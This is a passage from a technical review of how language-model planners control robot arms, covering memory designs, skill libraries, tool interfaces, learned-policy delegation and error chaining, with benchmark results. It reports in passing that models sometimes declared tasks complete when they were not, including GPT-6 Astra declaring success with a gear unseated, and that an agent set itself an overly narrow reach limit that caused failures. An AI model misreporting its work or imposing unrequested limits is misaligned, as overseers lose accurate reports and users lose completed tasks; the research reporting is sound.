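The harness kept every k-th frame, starting with the first, and always added the last. The simulator records 20 frames per second, and the main run used k = 3, or one frame every 0.15 seconds. The harness dropped nothing else and summarized nothing. Every call contained the goal, any introductory video, all the earlier sampled frames and the model's earlier answers, which included descriptions of what had happened. The episodes were short enough for all of this to fit easily in the context window. The final request in an episode had a median length of 16,500 tokens and a maximum of 49,900.

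GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 737 of the 800 episodes, or 92.1%. Jedlicki and colleagues compare this with three earlier results.

| System | What controls the arm | Training on RoboMME | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with the whole episode in context | Model chooses gripper positions; a motion planner reaches them | None | 92.1% |
| Human players | Person chooses skills; a planner with hidden simulator information performs them | None | 90.5% |
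| Three-part system with GPT-6 Astra as planner | A trained VLA, with a learned monitor of completion | VLA and monitor | 79.1% |
| PonderPounce-9B, the best trained entry on the leaderboard | A learned controller that outputs joint angles | 1,587 demonstrations | 60.8% |

This table doesn't establish that full context works better than memory modules, because each row differs from the others in several ways. The people had an easier interface, since they didn't have to place the gripper themselves. The three-part system used the same model as the 92.1% run, but a different component moved the arm and another decided when a step was complete. PonderPounce used a much smaller model, and its 60.8% partly reflects a shortage of demonstrations, since it reached 75.5% with nine times as much training data.

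The 92.1% run also doesn't show which part of its context mattered. GPT-6 Astra got information about the past from old images, its own descriptions and the record of its actions, and the study didn't remove any of them. To settle this, Jedlicki and colleagues propose giving the model the goal and the introductory video plus only one of the following: the latest observation, the old images, the old text, or a recent stretch of history.

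The prompt also affected the score. In an earlier full run, the model failed all 50 episodes of a task that involved left and right, because the front camera faces the robot and shows the two sides reversed. When the prompt included one sentence about this reversal, the model succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes, which adds about six points to the total score.

Few of the 63 failures look like forgetting, although the audit classified what the robot did and did not try to diagnose memory. In 25 of them, the model declared the task complete too early. Of these, 23 came from MoveCube, in which the robot must move a cube the way a video demonstrates. The model solved all 21 MoveCube episodes that required picking up the cube. In the 23 that it ended too early, it correctly described pushing the cube with the gripper or a stick but stopped with the gripper closed, and the benchmark counts a push as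 complete only if the gripper is open.

Another 23 failures came from StopCube, in which the robot must press a button to stop a moving cube on a target the second time it arrives, for example. The fingers touched the button by accident in 12 episodes and pressed it too late in 11. The model's last description named an arrival in every case, but nobody checked this against the cube's real position, so the model may sometimes have miscounted. The other 15 failures were five motion-planning errors, four target positions at the edge of the arm's reach, three unreadable answers and three other handling errors.

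A side experiment isolates the effect of frame rate on memory better than the main comparison does. The model used the human players' interface, choosing a skill and a point in the image. With one frame every 1.5 seconds (k = 30), it succeeded in 77.8% of episodes. Five of the tasks depended on brief events, such as two containers swapping places. On those tasks, providing frames more often (k = 3) raised the number of successes from 159 to 239 out of 250, with the same model and planner. At the lower frame rate, the context often didn't include the decisive moment.

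A second correction addressed a false statement in the benchmark's prompt that the gripper reopens after pressing a button. Adding a note that it stays closed raised successes on the affected task from 14 to 50 out of 50. With both corrections, the overall success rate rose to 92.3%. But a more complete record seems to help only a model that can use it. With the same corrections on the same 300 episodes, the older GPT-4o went from 52 successes to 61, a change small enough to be chance.

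Jedlicki and colleagues also tried a correction for StopCube in which they told the model when waiting no longer had any effect and how long a press takes. This brought the overall rate to 94.6%. But the correction revealed the planner's timing, so they don't count the result as evidence that the model can time a press by sight.

### When a separate store helps

GPT-6 Astra could use the raw history because the same component held the history and chose the movements. Most VLAs choose movements from the current images or a short stretch of recent ones. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees a card with a number on it and must press a button that many times. After the first press, the camera shows the same scene whether the robot should press again or stop. More training on pressing buttons can't resolve this, because the missing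 information isn't in the image.

HyMeS tracks the task in a program and leaves the VLA's weights unchanged. The program stores the plan, the current stage, the target object, the number of completed repetitions, and lasting changes. A coding agent writes the program and improves it over practice episodes, but the program's rules stay fixed during the test.

To influence the arm, HyMeS intervenes while the VLA is generating a movement. The VLA starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of actions a. HyMeS changes the direction v of each refinement:

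```
v̂ = v + λ ∇R(a)
```

R is a score that the program selects for the current stage. For a reaching stage, R increases as the movement would bring the gripper closer to the remembered target. Its gradient, ∇R, is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and λ sets the strength of the push. HyMeS reduces λ as the gripper approaches the object, so that the VLA's trained skill handles the contact. The program moves to the next stage and updates the count only when at least three of the last five checks indicate that the current stage is complete. Each check uses joint readings and a vision-language model applied to recent frames.

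On 12 simulated tasks with 160 episodes, HyMeS raised the success rate from 41.3% to 60.1% with the same VLA weights. Counting improved most, from 20% to 50%. PrediMem, which gives a planning model recent and selected past frames, reached 45.6% overall. On a real arm, HyMeS succeeded in 20 of 35 trials, compared with 9 of 35 for the VLA alone.

Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where the VLA could make the necessary movements but failed because it lacked history. The test is therefore useful for evaluating memory, but it is a poor guide to the average benefit on household tasks. The comparison also measures the combined effect of the stored state and the steering. HyMeS's 60.1% and GPT-6 Astra's 92.1% come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which design is better.

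The results also show that a bad memory can lower an agent's success rate. When the target was hidden from view, PrediMem succeeded in 31.7% of episodes, compared with 40% for the VLA without any memory. HyMeS reached 47%, but it depends heavily on its completion checks. In a test on six tasks, its success rate fell from 71.7% to 50% when those checks used only the camera.

A separate store is also hard to avoid when the relevant fact comes from an earlier day. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* tests this with 438 simulated episodes in two stages. In the first stage, the instruction contains everything the robot needs, including which mug is the user's favourite. In the second, the scene and goal are the same, but the user asks only for "my favourite mug". The difference in success between the two stages measures how well the agent uses its logs. The simulator supplies perfect perception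 and movement, and the search always returns the right log.

GPT-4o succeeded in 95.0% of episodes when it had complete instructions, 85.1% when it needed one log, and 63.9% when it had to combine two. Llama-3.1-70B's success rate fell from 90.0% to 66.7% to 8.3% across the same conditions. The percentages for two logs are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that there were only 36 such tasks. The models date from 2024, and the success rates of current ones would probably fall less.

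The agents handled single labelled objects fairly well but routines poorly. When asked to set up for playtime, one agent made a sensible guess and put the toys on the table in the TV room, although its logs showed that this user wanted them on the bench. Adding a separate user profile, a graph that links the user to particular objects and to the ordered steps of each routine, improved results for all the models tested. The agents also kept their full logs, which supplied the examples that summaries had removed.

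EmbodiedMemory-Bench is broader, with 2,554 episodes. In each, the agent receives a history, typically of about 80 steps or more, and then has eight actions to complete a new task. It may have to find an object it once saw among others, go to the latest location of something that moved, avoid a container that wouldn't open, or handle a new object using a rule it learned from corrections. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model with the complete text history, averaged 64.2% over the four kinds of task. The benchmark's published results don't include GPT-6 Astra.

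Adding raw images to the history lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 36.6% to 26.2% on 800 episodes. The harness filled the remaining context with past images, which increased the input from about 42,000 tokens to 206,000. This seems to contradict the RoboMME result, but that study used a much stronger model and shorter histories in which most frames concerned the task, while most of the history here is deliberately irrelevant.

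Embodied-Memorizer raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 35.3% to 58.9% on the full benchmark. Three of the four other memory systems that Liang, Zhong and colleagues tested scored below the plain text history. The fourth, TeleMem, did very well at tracking changes (72.0%) but very badly at avoiding known failures (4.2%). Embodied-Memorizer's stores helped with different tasks. Removing the event list cut success at avoiding known failures from 44.1% to 27.4%, and removing the images cut success at finding previously seen objects from 71.2% to 51.7%.

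Better organization may account for only part of the 23.6-point gain. Embodied-Memorizer had access to the past images when it wrote its records, while the plain history contained only text and the latest image. It also planned several actions per call instead of one. But raw images alone lowered success, so selecting and organizing them probably accounts for much of the improvement. The benefit also varied by model. Mistral Small 3.1 improved by 16.4 points on average but became worse at finding objects it had seen.

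### How skill libraries grow and decay

A wrong skill can do more harm than a wrong note about a mug, because it can spoil every task that calls it. Li and colleagues find six ways to decide what enters a skill library. A system may keep whatever succeeded, ask a model to judge the outcome, read the simulator's hidden state or ask a person. It may also compare the new entry with the current one from fresh starting conditions, or apply a checklist that includes the entry's scope and origin.

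RoboBridge, which stores written procedures, uses the comparison from fresh starting conditions. Without this comparison, its success rate fell from 83% to 69% on one set of simulated household tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. Skill2Real, which stores code, has an equivalent step, and its success rate fell from 56.3% to 43.0% when that step was removed.

The comparison needs enough trials to detect a difference. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, a harness kept a revision only if it beat the current version on the same cases. With 100 trials per round, success on unseen cases rose from 51% to 67%. With five trials per round, the final version scored 47%, below the starting point. The trials must also cover more than the case that prompted the change. DynaHarness, which also tests its revisions, took a routine for putting things into a microwave and applied it to every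 kitchen fixture. The change passed its test but then led to 79 fewer successes on tasks involving a stove.

Even useful entries can interfere with one another. ASPIRE, a system in which coding agents share tested repairs, applied a library from one set of tasks to ten new ones. Average success rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with a library built from 90 tasks. But success at turning on a stove and placing a moka pot on it fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90. In a test of 300 episodes, the agent using PRACTICE, which stores sequences of actions with preconditions, succeeded in 58 that it would have failed without the stored sequences, but failed in 32 that it could manage alone.

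The content of a library can matter more than which model wrote it. On RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered simulated tasks, Wang, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 46.9% of episodes with no library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol's own library contained mostly recipes for locating objects and few checks on its grasp, and the model kept adjusting old thresholds after they failed in a new scene. Across five models and five groups of tasks, libraries raised success rates by an average of 12 percentage points where the model succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without one. The average gain was three points below that range and less than one point above it.

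Lessons can also become too general. In the same study's tests on real arms, a Claude Fable 5.1 agent set itself a reach limit of 0.49 metres with the gripper vertical, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extends the reach to 0.56 metres. Two test scenes required reaching beyond the limit, and the robot failed both. In 87 of the 116 failed or partly successful trials, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen, typically after one incident during practice.

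Researchers have studied how to add entries to memory much more than how to maintain them. RoboBridge scored 83% and 94% on two task sets, and 44% and 57% when it could add entries but not revise them. Yet ASPIRE checks an entry only when it enters the library and has no procedure for removing it later. Li and colleagues found no robotics study that changes the camera, the robot or its functions in a controlled way and then counts how many stored skills still work. The nearest evidence concerns whole programs that Opus 5 wrote for one group of tasks. These succeeded in 94.4% of episodes under normal conditions and 9% after the scene camera moved, because they did not check where the camera was.

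A library can also block improvements. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes 123 rounds in which coding agents tried to improve a simulated kitchen robot. The agents accepted 57 changes, but the robot never completed its target task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. For much of the run, the harness wrongly treated some of the agents' requests for new perception models as code changes. It tested them and recorded them as failed attempts because they couldn't move the robot. The agents later read this history and decided not to ask again, although nobody had ever looked for the models.

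To fix this, Wang labeled each idea as tested and rejected, untestable, stopped by a technical fault, pending or never run, and counted only the first label against the idea. Wang also recommends that a conclusion expire when the evaluator behind it changes, but didn't test this rule. Removing bad skills depends on the evaluator too. Ratchet, an analysis that Li and colleagues cite, shows that if the evaluator marks failures as successes often enough, the score of a skill that never works will stay above the removal threshold no matter how many trials the system runs.

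## Tools and skills: how decisions become movement

After the memory supplies the mug's last known location and the planner chooses "pick up the red mug" as the next step, software has to turn those words into joint movements. The model usually makes one short request, and a chain of programs acts on it. Most of these programs return an answer even when it is wrong.

### One command for the red mug

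Pigey is a system in which a general-purpose model directs a robot arm through a handful of tools. Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, publish its tool definitions. One call to its `Pick` tool sets off the whole chain, and might look like this:

```
{"name": "Pick", "input": {"label": "red mug"}}
```

The harness parses this text and compares it with the tool's definition. If a bracket or argument is missing, or the tool name is unknown, the harness stops the call before the arm moves and can return the specific error to the model. Pigey's instructions also require the label to match one that the object detector returned in the latest observation. Without this rule, according to Galanti and colleagues, a detector given a free-text name often attaches it to whatever object stands out. If the counter holds only a red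 bowl, the detector may label the bowl "red mug".

Next, the detector finds the mug, a segmentation program marks its pixels, and a depth estimate gives its distance z. For a pixel at column u and row v, the position relative to the camera is:

```
x = (u − u₀) · z / f
y = (v − v₀) · z / f
```

Here (u₀, v₀) is the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels. A further calculation converts the result to coordinates measured from the robot's base. Suppose f is 600 and the mug's handle is 150 pixels right of centre and 0.80 metres away, so that x is 0.20 metres. If the depth value comes from the wall visible through the handle, at 1.10 metres, x becomes 0.275 metres and the target lies 30 centimetres too deep, an error the model cannot detect from the coordinates alone.

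A tool can return some sign of its own reliability. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) built PyRUA-Lean, in which the model controls a robot by writing short Python programs. In one version, the function that locates objects also returns the number of cameras that agreed, since a single camera without depth can't measure an object's height.

A grasp program then proposes positions for the hand, and inverse kinematics looks for joint angles q that put the hand at the desired pose p. That means solving h(q) = p, where h uses the arm's geometry to calculate the hand's pose from the joint angles. If the mug is out of reach, there is no solution. Otherwise there may be several, such as one with the elbow up and one with it down. PyRUA-Lean's movement function reports whether the arm reached the pose and, if not, which nearby poses it could reach. The harness in the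 RoboMME experiments, by contrast, could fail to report that a target was out of reach.

An inverse-kinematics solution can also be unsafe. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose hand positions for a simulated two-armed robot, and the harness passed them to the solver with no limit on speed. In 31 of 510 episodes, a wrist turned by at least 90 degrees within 0.8 seconds, a movement that could damage a real motor.

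The motion planner looks for a path that avoids every obstacle in its map. If the depth camera misses a glass jar, the planner may return a "collision-free" path through it. Pigey returns a specific failure to the model when the planner finds no path, there is no workable grasp, the target is out of reach or the step limit runs out.

Finally the arm follows the path, the fingers close, and Pigey measures the gap between them. If the grasping software reports success but the gripper is empty, the harness changes the result to a failure. It then sends the model a wrist-camera image, the hand's position, the gap and a yes-or-no grasp signal. The signal would also be "yes" if the gripper held a bowl, so the model still has to identify the object in the image.

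### Six kinds of tool failure

Errors along this path fall into six classes. They differ most in what the model receives afterwards.

| Failure | Example | What the model typically receives |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't exist | It calls `dry_object` on the wet mug | An error with the unknown name |
| Wrong argument | It asks for "coffee cup" when the label is "red mug" | An error, if the harness checks arguments |
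| Wrong assumption about the tool | It expects a straight-line movement to steer around the kettle | The arm's new position, with the kettle on its side |
| Wrong perception returned as fact | It gets the bowl's position under the mug's name | An ordinary-looking position |
| Silent failure | The mug slips out on the way to the desk | Confirmation that the arm reached the desk |
| Delegation to a tool that is bad at the task | It asks a learned policy to hang the mug on a narrow hook | New images, after the policy has used up its steps |

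The first two do little harm when the harness catches them, because nothing has moved. A wrong assumption leads to at least one failed attempt. In one EBench episode, GPT-6 Astra tried to sweep coffee beans off a table and passed above them. Its prompt had warned that the hand's height reading wasn't its height above the table. It applied that warning and swept again 25 millimetres lower, but never finished the task.

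Failures that produce no error signal are hard to correct, even for a model that reasons well. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks, PyRUA-Lean with GPT-6 Astra failed all 50 episodes that required pressing buttons a given number of times, while a trained policy succeeded in 96%. Si and colleagues note that the agent gets no report of whether a press registered, but they didn't examine these failures individually.

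When models control the hand directly, physical errors far outnumber errors of choice. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra state the purpose of each movement, then sorted the failed movements from 12 benchmarks. Failed grasps were the most common type in general manipulation, and movements that contradicted the stated object, category or order made up only 0.2%. This figure may understate errors of choice, because if the model says it will pick up the wrong mug and does so, the movement matches its stated purpose.

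### Tool calls or written code

A model can issue its tool calls one at a time or write a program that makes several. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the same eight functions. All ten models tested wrote code, and the nine that supported tool calling also called the functions one at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93.5% with tool calls and 92.6% with code. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with tool calls (87.0% against 73.1%), and GPT-5 did better with code (90.7% against 85.2%). Small models did much better with code. Falcon-H1-7B, made by the institute behind the study, scored 84.3% with code and 14.8% with tool calls.

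These scores include half credit for partial solutions, as judged by three other language models that compared each sequence of actions with a reference answer. If only complete solutions count, the four large models solved 163 of 216 tasks with tool calls and 152 with code. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other three together solved more tasks with code than with tool calls.

The scored runs also involved no physical execution. The test software returned placeholder positions and counted any correctly formatted movement as successful. ALRM therefore shows whether models can write suitable commands, but not which interface works better when an object slips.

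Si and colleagues compared the two interfaces in physics simulation, giving GPT-6 Astra the same movement, perception and VLA tools in both. In the tool-calling version, each movement automatically returns three camera images. In PyRUA-Lean, the model writes a short program that can attempt a grasp, check the gripper and try again before the next model call. Variables stay available to later programs, and the model receives only the text and images that its code requests.

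PyRUA-Lean, which uses code, succeeded on 71.7% of 700 task instances, compared with 63.1% for tool calling. It solved 96 instances that tool calling did not, and failed on 36 that tool calling solved. On instances that both solved, PyRUA-Lean needed an average of 8.7 model calls, compared with 17.0 for tool calling.

That saving probably also explains much of the gain in success. Each episode was usually limited to 40 model calls, however many movements a call contained. In 52 of the 96 instances that only code solved, the tool-calling agent had run out of calls. The other 44 aren't many more than the 36 that only the tool-calling agent solved, and in some of the 44 the same VLA call happened to work in one run and fail in the other. However, more calls might not have led to success in all 52, so these results don't show that the interfaces are equally good.

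The code and tool-calling agents also differed in how they received images and state. When Si and colleagues made the tool-calling agent request its images, its success rate on one benchmark fell from 83.0% to 68.5%, so sending fewer images doesn't by itself explain the advantage of code. That advantage also varied with written guidance. On the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, without a VLA, code led by 26 percentage points when both agents had an operating guide and by 6 when neither did. The guide lowered the tool-calling agent's success rate from 60.4% to 42.8%.

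Ge and colleagues had found that models did better when they chose each tool after seeing the last result than when they wrote one program in advance. PyRUA-Lean's result is compatible with that finding, because PyRUA-Lean also lets the model look at the scene between programs.

Larger gaps appear when the code interface comes with better tools. On RoboDojo, PyRUA-Lean averaged 51.6%, compared with 22.5% when the same model controlled the hand directly, but PyRUA-Lean also had a segmentation model, more reasoning effort and a different prompt. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports an average of 84.4% on these tasks for programs that stayed fixed during the test. That average conflicts with the paper's own results for three of the five equally weighted task groups (74.0%, 56.0% and 41.2%), because perfect scores in the other two would bring the average to only 74.2%.

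*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared three harnesses on 60 simulated episodes with a low-cost arm and the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Direct tool calls for hand movements succeeded in 21 episodes. PyRUA-Lean succeeded in 40, and in 51 when its code could delegate grasping to Galaxea 0.5, a VLA trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded in 32.

The code harness also supplied segmentation, 3D localization and inverse kinematics, so the rise from 21 to 40 successes can't be credited to writing code alone. With direct calls, the model succeeded in only one of the 24 episodes that involved putting objects in a bin, but in 20 of the other 36, which tested placement relative to other objects. It mainly lacked a reliable way to grasp, which better perception tools could supply whether the model writes code or makes direct calls.

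The choice of episodes affects the comparison with the VLA, Galaxea 0.5. Hickok selected half of the episodes because learned policies had rarely solved them. On this hard half, Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 13% of episodes and the combined agent in 77%, while both succeeded in 93% on the easy half. The combined agent also led on the full benchmark of 916 episodes, scoring 83.2 against 60.8. On a real arm, it succeeded in 29 of 45 trials and Galaxea 0.5 in 24, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulator paused and the real arm held still while the model computed.

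### Learned policies as tools

Unlike most tools, a VLA makes many decisions of its own before returning control. Designers have to choose what the planner passes to the VLA and when it gets control back. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) compares these choices across systems. In Hi Robot, the planner sends the VLA a short instruction every second, or sooner if the user speaks. Agentic GR00T 2 also tells the VLA which arm to use and where to grasp and release, and it consults the planner after a release, a confirmed completion or a time-out. Hickok notes that Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2 similarly hands movement to any VLA.

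*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA only for contact, such as gripping an awkward object or turning a tap. Its planner has six conventional functions for moving the arm, turning the wrist and operating the gripper, plus `VLA_ACT`, which takes an instruction and a stopping condition. To pick up the mug, the planner would first move the hand to a place from which the VLA tends to succeed, then call the VLA in short bursts. If the fingers close on nothing, the planner can reposition the hand and call the VLA again.

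On the standard LIBERO tasks, Harness VLA succeeded 96.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 95.3% for the VLA alone. On LIBERO-Pro, which moves the objects or changes the instruction, it beat the strongest relevant baseline by 38.6 percentage points. The planner seems to help most when the VLA can already perform the movement but the arrangement is new. Part of the gain may come from practice, because the agent first explored each task from one starting state, with resets, and stored a successful sequence of calls.

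Pigey combines a VLA with a conventional grasp planner. It uses the grasp planner for rigid objects on the table and the VLA for cloth, cables and objects inside containers. It sends the VLA only a short command, such as "put the red cup on the plate", because extra description makes the VLA less reliable. On 30 real-robot tasks with five trials each, Pigey succeeded in 97.3% of trials. The VLA succeeded in 16.7% when given the full instruction directly. TiPToP, the system that supplies Pigey's grasp planner, succeeded in 48.7%. Most tasks tested reasoning, for example by asking for something to mend a broken mug. On four simple pick-and-place tasks, the VLA alone succeeded in 95% of trials.

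### When the planner hands over badly

EBench shows more clearly how a strong model and a learned policy interact. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 household, shop and assembly tasks, with 510 episodes per set-up. The model received ordinary camera images, the robot's state and notes from one demonstration of each task. In one set-up it chose every hand position itself. In two others it could also call a trained policy for up to 300 simulation steps (10 seconds). The policy was the VLA π0.5 in one of these and InternW0-Δ in the other. InternW0-Δ is a world-action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Both policies had trained on demonstrations of these tasks.

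| Set-up (success rates, %) | All tasks | Short tasks | Long tasks | High-precision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 46.7 | 73.2 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| π0.5 alone | 41.4 | 52.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 | 53.0 | 70.5 | 40.2 | 7.5 |
| InternW0-Δ alone | 49.2 | 59.1 | 42.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0 | 77.3 | 40.4 | 12.5 |
| OpenWAM-α alone (best trained policy) | 55.3 | 65.9 | 47.6 | 32.5 |

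Each combination beat both of its parts overall, but the better one was less than a point ahead of OpenWAM-α, which ran without a language model planner. With π0.5, the agent completed 91 episodes that GPT-6 Astra had failed alone, but failed 59 that GPT-6 Astra had completed. With InternW0-Δ, it gained 96 successes and lost 49. The success rate for loading a dishwasher rose from 5% to 60% with π0.5 and 75% with InternW0-Δ, while the rate for putting a peg in a hole fell from 20% to 5% and 0%, respectively.

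GPT-6 Astra delegated heavily to the policy even on tasks where the policy usually failed. Its first movement command called the policy in every episode, and the policy carried out about two thirds of all steps. On the seven tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded at most 10% of the time, π0.5 still carried out 60% of the steps. Wu and colleagues also saw over-delegation to a VLA in Embo-Harness. In Yao and colleagues' tests, choosing the better of the model and the policy for each task in hindsight would have given success rates of 56.2% with π0.5 and 60.8% with InternW0-Δ, higher than the combinations achieved.

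The harness also gave the policy the same whole-task instruction at every call, so GPT-6 Astra could choose how long the policy ran but couldn't pass it a subgoal. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra called π0.5 to verify that a gear stayed in place, which the policy couldn't do, and then declared success even though the gear was unseated. This limitation comes from the harness, and Pigey avoids it by passing only subgoals. But a policy trained on whole tasks may not follow subgoals well.

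Objects also fell when control returned to the model. Its next command often moved one arm without instructing the other to keep its grip on an object. This happened 338 times after calls to π0.5, and in 17% of those cases a loss or other disruption followed within two calls. The rate was 6.5% when GPT-6 Astra made the same omission after one of its own commands. With InternW0-Δ, the corresponding rates were 19% and 9.9%.

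### How much one tool should do

A large tool reduces the number of decisions the model has to make. In Ge and colleagues' comparison, agents with large tools made 3.5 to 10 calls per episode, each lasting 29 to 72 seconds, while agents that controlled the fingertips directly made 21 to 25.6 calls of about 20 seconds each. Every extra call is another chance to choose a wrong position or lose track of which arm is holding the mug.

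When one tool handles a large part of a job, a failure partway through can go unnoticed until the tool finishes. TiPToP carries out an entire pick-and-place from one plan without looking again. If the mug slips, the arm still moves to the desk and opens its empty gripper. Pigey splits the same job into `Pick` and `DropAbove` and checks the grasp between them. On the simple tasks, Pigey succeeded in all 20 trials and TiPToP in 16. Pigey could also retry and switch to the VLA, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

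Even small commands can run too long when a robot is touching an object. Under direct control in EBench, a typical command ran for 48 simulation steps (1.6 seconds) before GPT-6 Astra received new images, while InternW0-Δ updated its movements every 10 steps. A bottle that tipped over early in a command could therefore roll away before GPT-6 Astra could respond.

Tool size can matter less when code calls the tools, because a program can call small tools and check each result without another model call. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) studies programs that call the model only when a "guard" detects a stall or failure. A guard might run `holding()` after a grasp and call the model if it returns false. But if the gripper has closed on the red bowl by mistake, a `holding()` test that measures only the gap between the fingers will return true, and the program will carry the bowl to the desk.

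## How errors spread when modules are chained

Fetching the red mug may take ten steps, all of which must succeed. The simplest model multiplies the steps' success rates. If each step succeeds 96.5% of the time, the task succeeds about 70% of the time (0.965¹⁰). For the task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

The full rule is:

```
P(task) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)
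```

Sₖ means that step k succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given that". This rule is exact whenever all the steps have to work. The 70% figure also depends on each step succeeding as often after the earlier steps as it does when tested alone.

That assumption often fails. A step can succeed but leave the scene in a state where the next step can't start. The model may also form a false belief, such as that the mug is in the dishwasher, and rely on it until the episode ends. If two modules run on the same language model, the second may repeat the first one's mistake instead of catching it.

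Dependence between steps can also raise the overall success rate above the product of the steps' individual success rates. For example, a dark kitchen may cause both the object detector and the grasp program to fail. Their failures then occur in the same episodes, which leaves more episodes without any failure.

### Skills that work alone but fail in sequence

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same skills alone and in sequence. The researchers trained versions of the VLA π0.5 on demonstrations from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities. To test a skill alone, they restored the simulator to the moment in a human demonstration just before that skill began. Picking up an object succeeded in 28 of 29 trials (96.5%), putting one on a surface in 6 of 6, and opening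 a door in 7 of 7. Navigation succeeded less often, in 27 of 35 trials (77%).

An agent then called these skills in order on ten tasks, such as making microwave popcorn, with three runs per task. Every 200 simulation steps, a vision-language model checked images from the head and wrist cameras, and the agent continued, retried or replanned. On average, the 30 runs completed 19.5% of the steps in a reference plan, ranging from 50% for turning on a radio to zero for hiding Easter eggs.

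A run can finish most of its plan and still miss the final condition, so progress of 19.5% doesn't mean that 19.5% of the tasks succeeded. In one round of ten runs, the simulator registered only the radio task as completed.

Weak navigation explains part of the result. The reference plans average about 12 steps. If a 12-step plan alternated between navigation and picking, with each skill succeeding as often as it did when tested alone, and stopped at the first failure, the product rule would predict a 17% success rate and 41% average progress. The real runs did much worse, even though the agent could retry. The comparison is rough because the real plans included other skills and one person scored progress from video against a single plan.

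Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed skill attempts from one round by the reasons given in the checker's output. In 58, the robot reached the object but didn't grasp, press or place it properly. In 37, the target was out of view or the robot went for the wrong object. In the other 35, navigation left the robot too far away for its arm to reach the target.

They trace all three groups to starting states that the clean demonstrations didn't cover, such as a shifted gripper or an odd camera angle. This is plausible, because the same networks had worked from clean states in the same task scenes. However, the study didn't reset the scene between chained skills, which would have tested this directly. Weak skills may also contribute. *Behavior-Skill* (2026), a benchmark that restores intermediate states of BEHAVIOR-1K tasks and tests each skill separately, reports that the VLAs it covers have limited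 ability to execute skills.

Other experiments strengthen the case that mismatched states between subtasks cause failures. *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) cites one in which changes in what the robot observed between subtasks cut the success of four policies by 34% to 67%. Training on thirty times as many demonstrations didn't remove the drop. In another, nine grasping policies all succeeded about 95% of the time on the first subtask, but their success on the next ranged from 0% to 78%. A policy's success rate at grasping is therefore a poor guide to whether the next skill can use the grasp.

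### Conditions at each handoff

One remedy is to check whether the next skill can start, as well as whether the last one finished. In a simple version tried by Rui and colleagues, the checker at first counted navigation as complete once the robot reached the target's area. When they required the target to be within arm's reach, navigation attempts in a ten-task round rose from 74 to 99, and the robot turned on the radio, a task it had previously failed. Because the gain was only one task, the result is better evidence of how the check works than of how much it helps.

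Xu and colleagues' system, BATON, extends Harness VLA, whose planner calls a VLA only for contact. BATON adds three kinds of condition written in ordinary language. The examples below apply them to the mug.

| Condition | When BATON uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Just before the VLA takes over | The wrist camera shows the mug between the open fingers |
| Entry | Between two subtasks | The wrist is level again after turning to open the cupboard |
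| Lookahead | Before the current subtask | The robot grips the mug by its body, because it must later hang the mug by its handle |

If an entry condition doesn't hold, BATON uses conventional movement functions to restore the scene before the next subtask. To meet the lookahead condition, it stores several ways of doing the same subtask and chooses one based on the rest of the plan, whereas most skill libraries keep only the first one that worked.

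BATON also practises the stages of a task separately, whereas Harness VLA explores the whole task until it succeeds once. If each of five stages takes three attempts on average, the product rule implies about 3⁵ = 243 full episodes before the first complete success. Practising the stages separately would take about 15 attempts, plus some for the boundaries between them. The estimate of 243 assumes that the agent learns nothing from partial successes, so it is probably too high.

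Xu and colleagues compared the two systems on 26 simulated household tasks, each with three to nine stages and typically more than 1,000 control steps. Both systems had the same VLA, segmentation model, language model and starting skill memory, and each got 20 practice episodes per task. On new object arrangements, BATON succeeded in 63.5% of episodes and Harness VLA in 23.1%. BATON completed 82.9% of the stages, and Harness VLA completed 37.9%.

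The 40-point difference comes from both the conditions and the new way of practising. On the 11 tasks with hidden objects, BATON scored 50% and Harness VLA, which rarely reached a first success during practice and so had little to store, scored zero. The gap was much smaller (87.5% against 75%) on tasks where the main difficulty was the order of loosely connected subtasks.

An ablation isolates the effect of the conditions better, because every version kept BATON's way of practising. Removing either of the conditions that link subtasks reduced the success rate to between 30% and 38%. Removing the readiness check reduced it less overall. On a real robot arm, BATON succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and Harness VLA in 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

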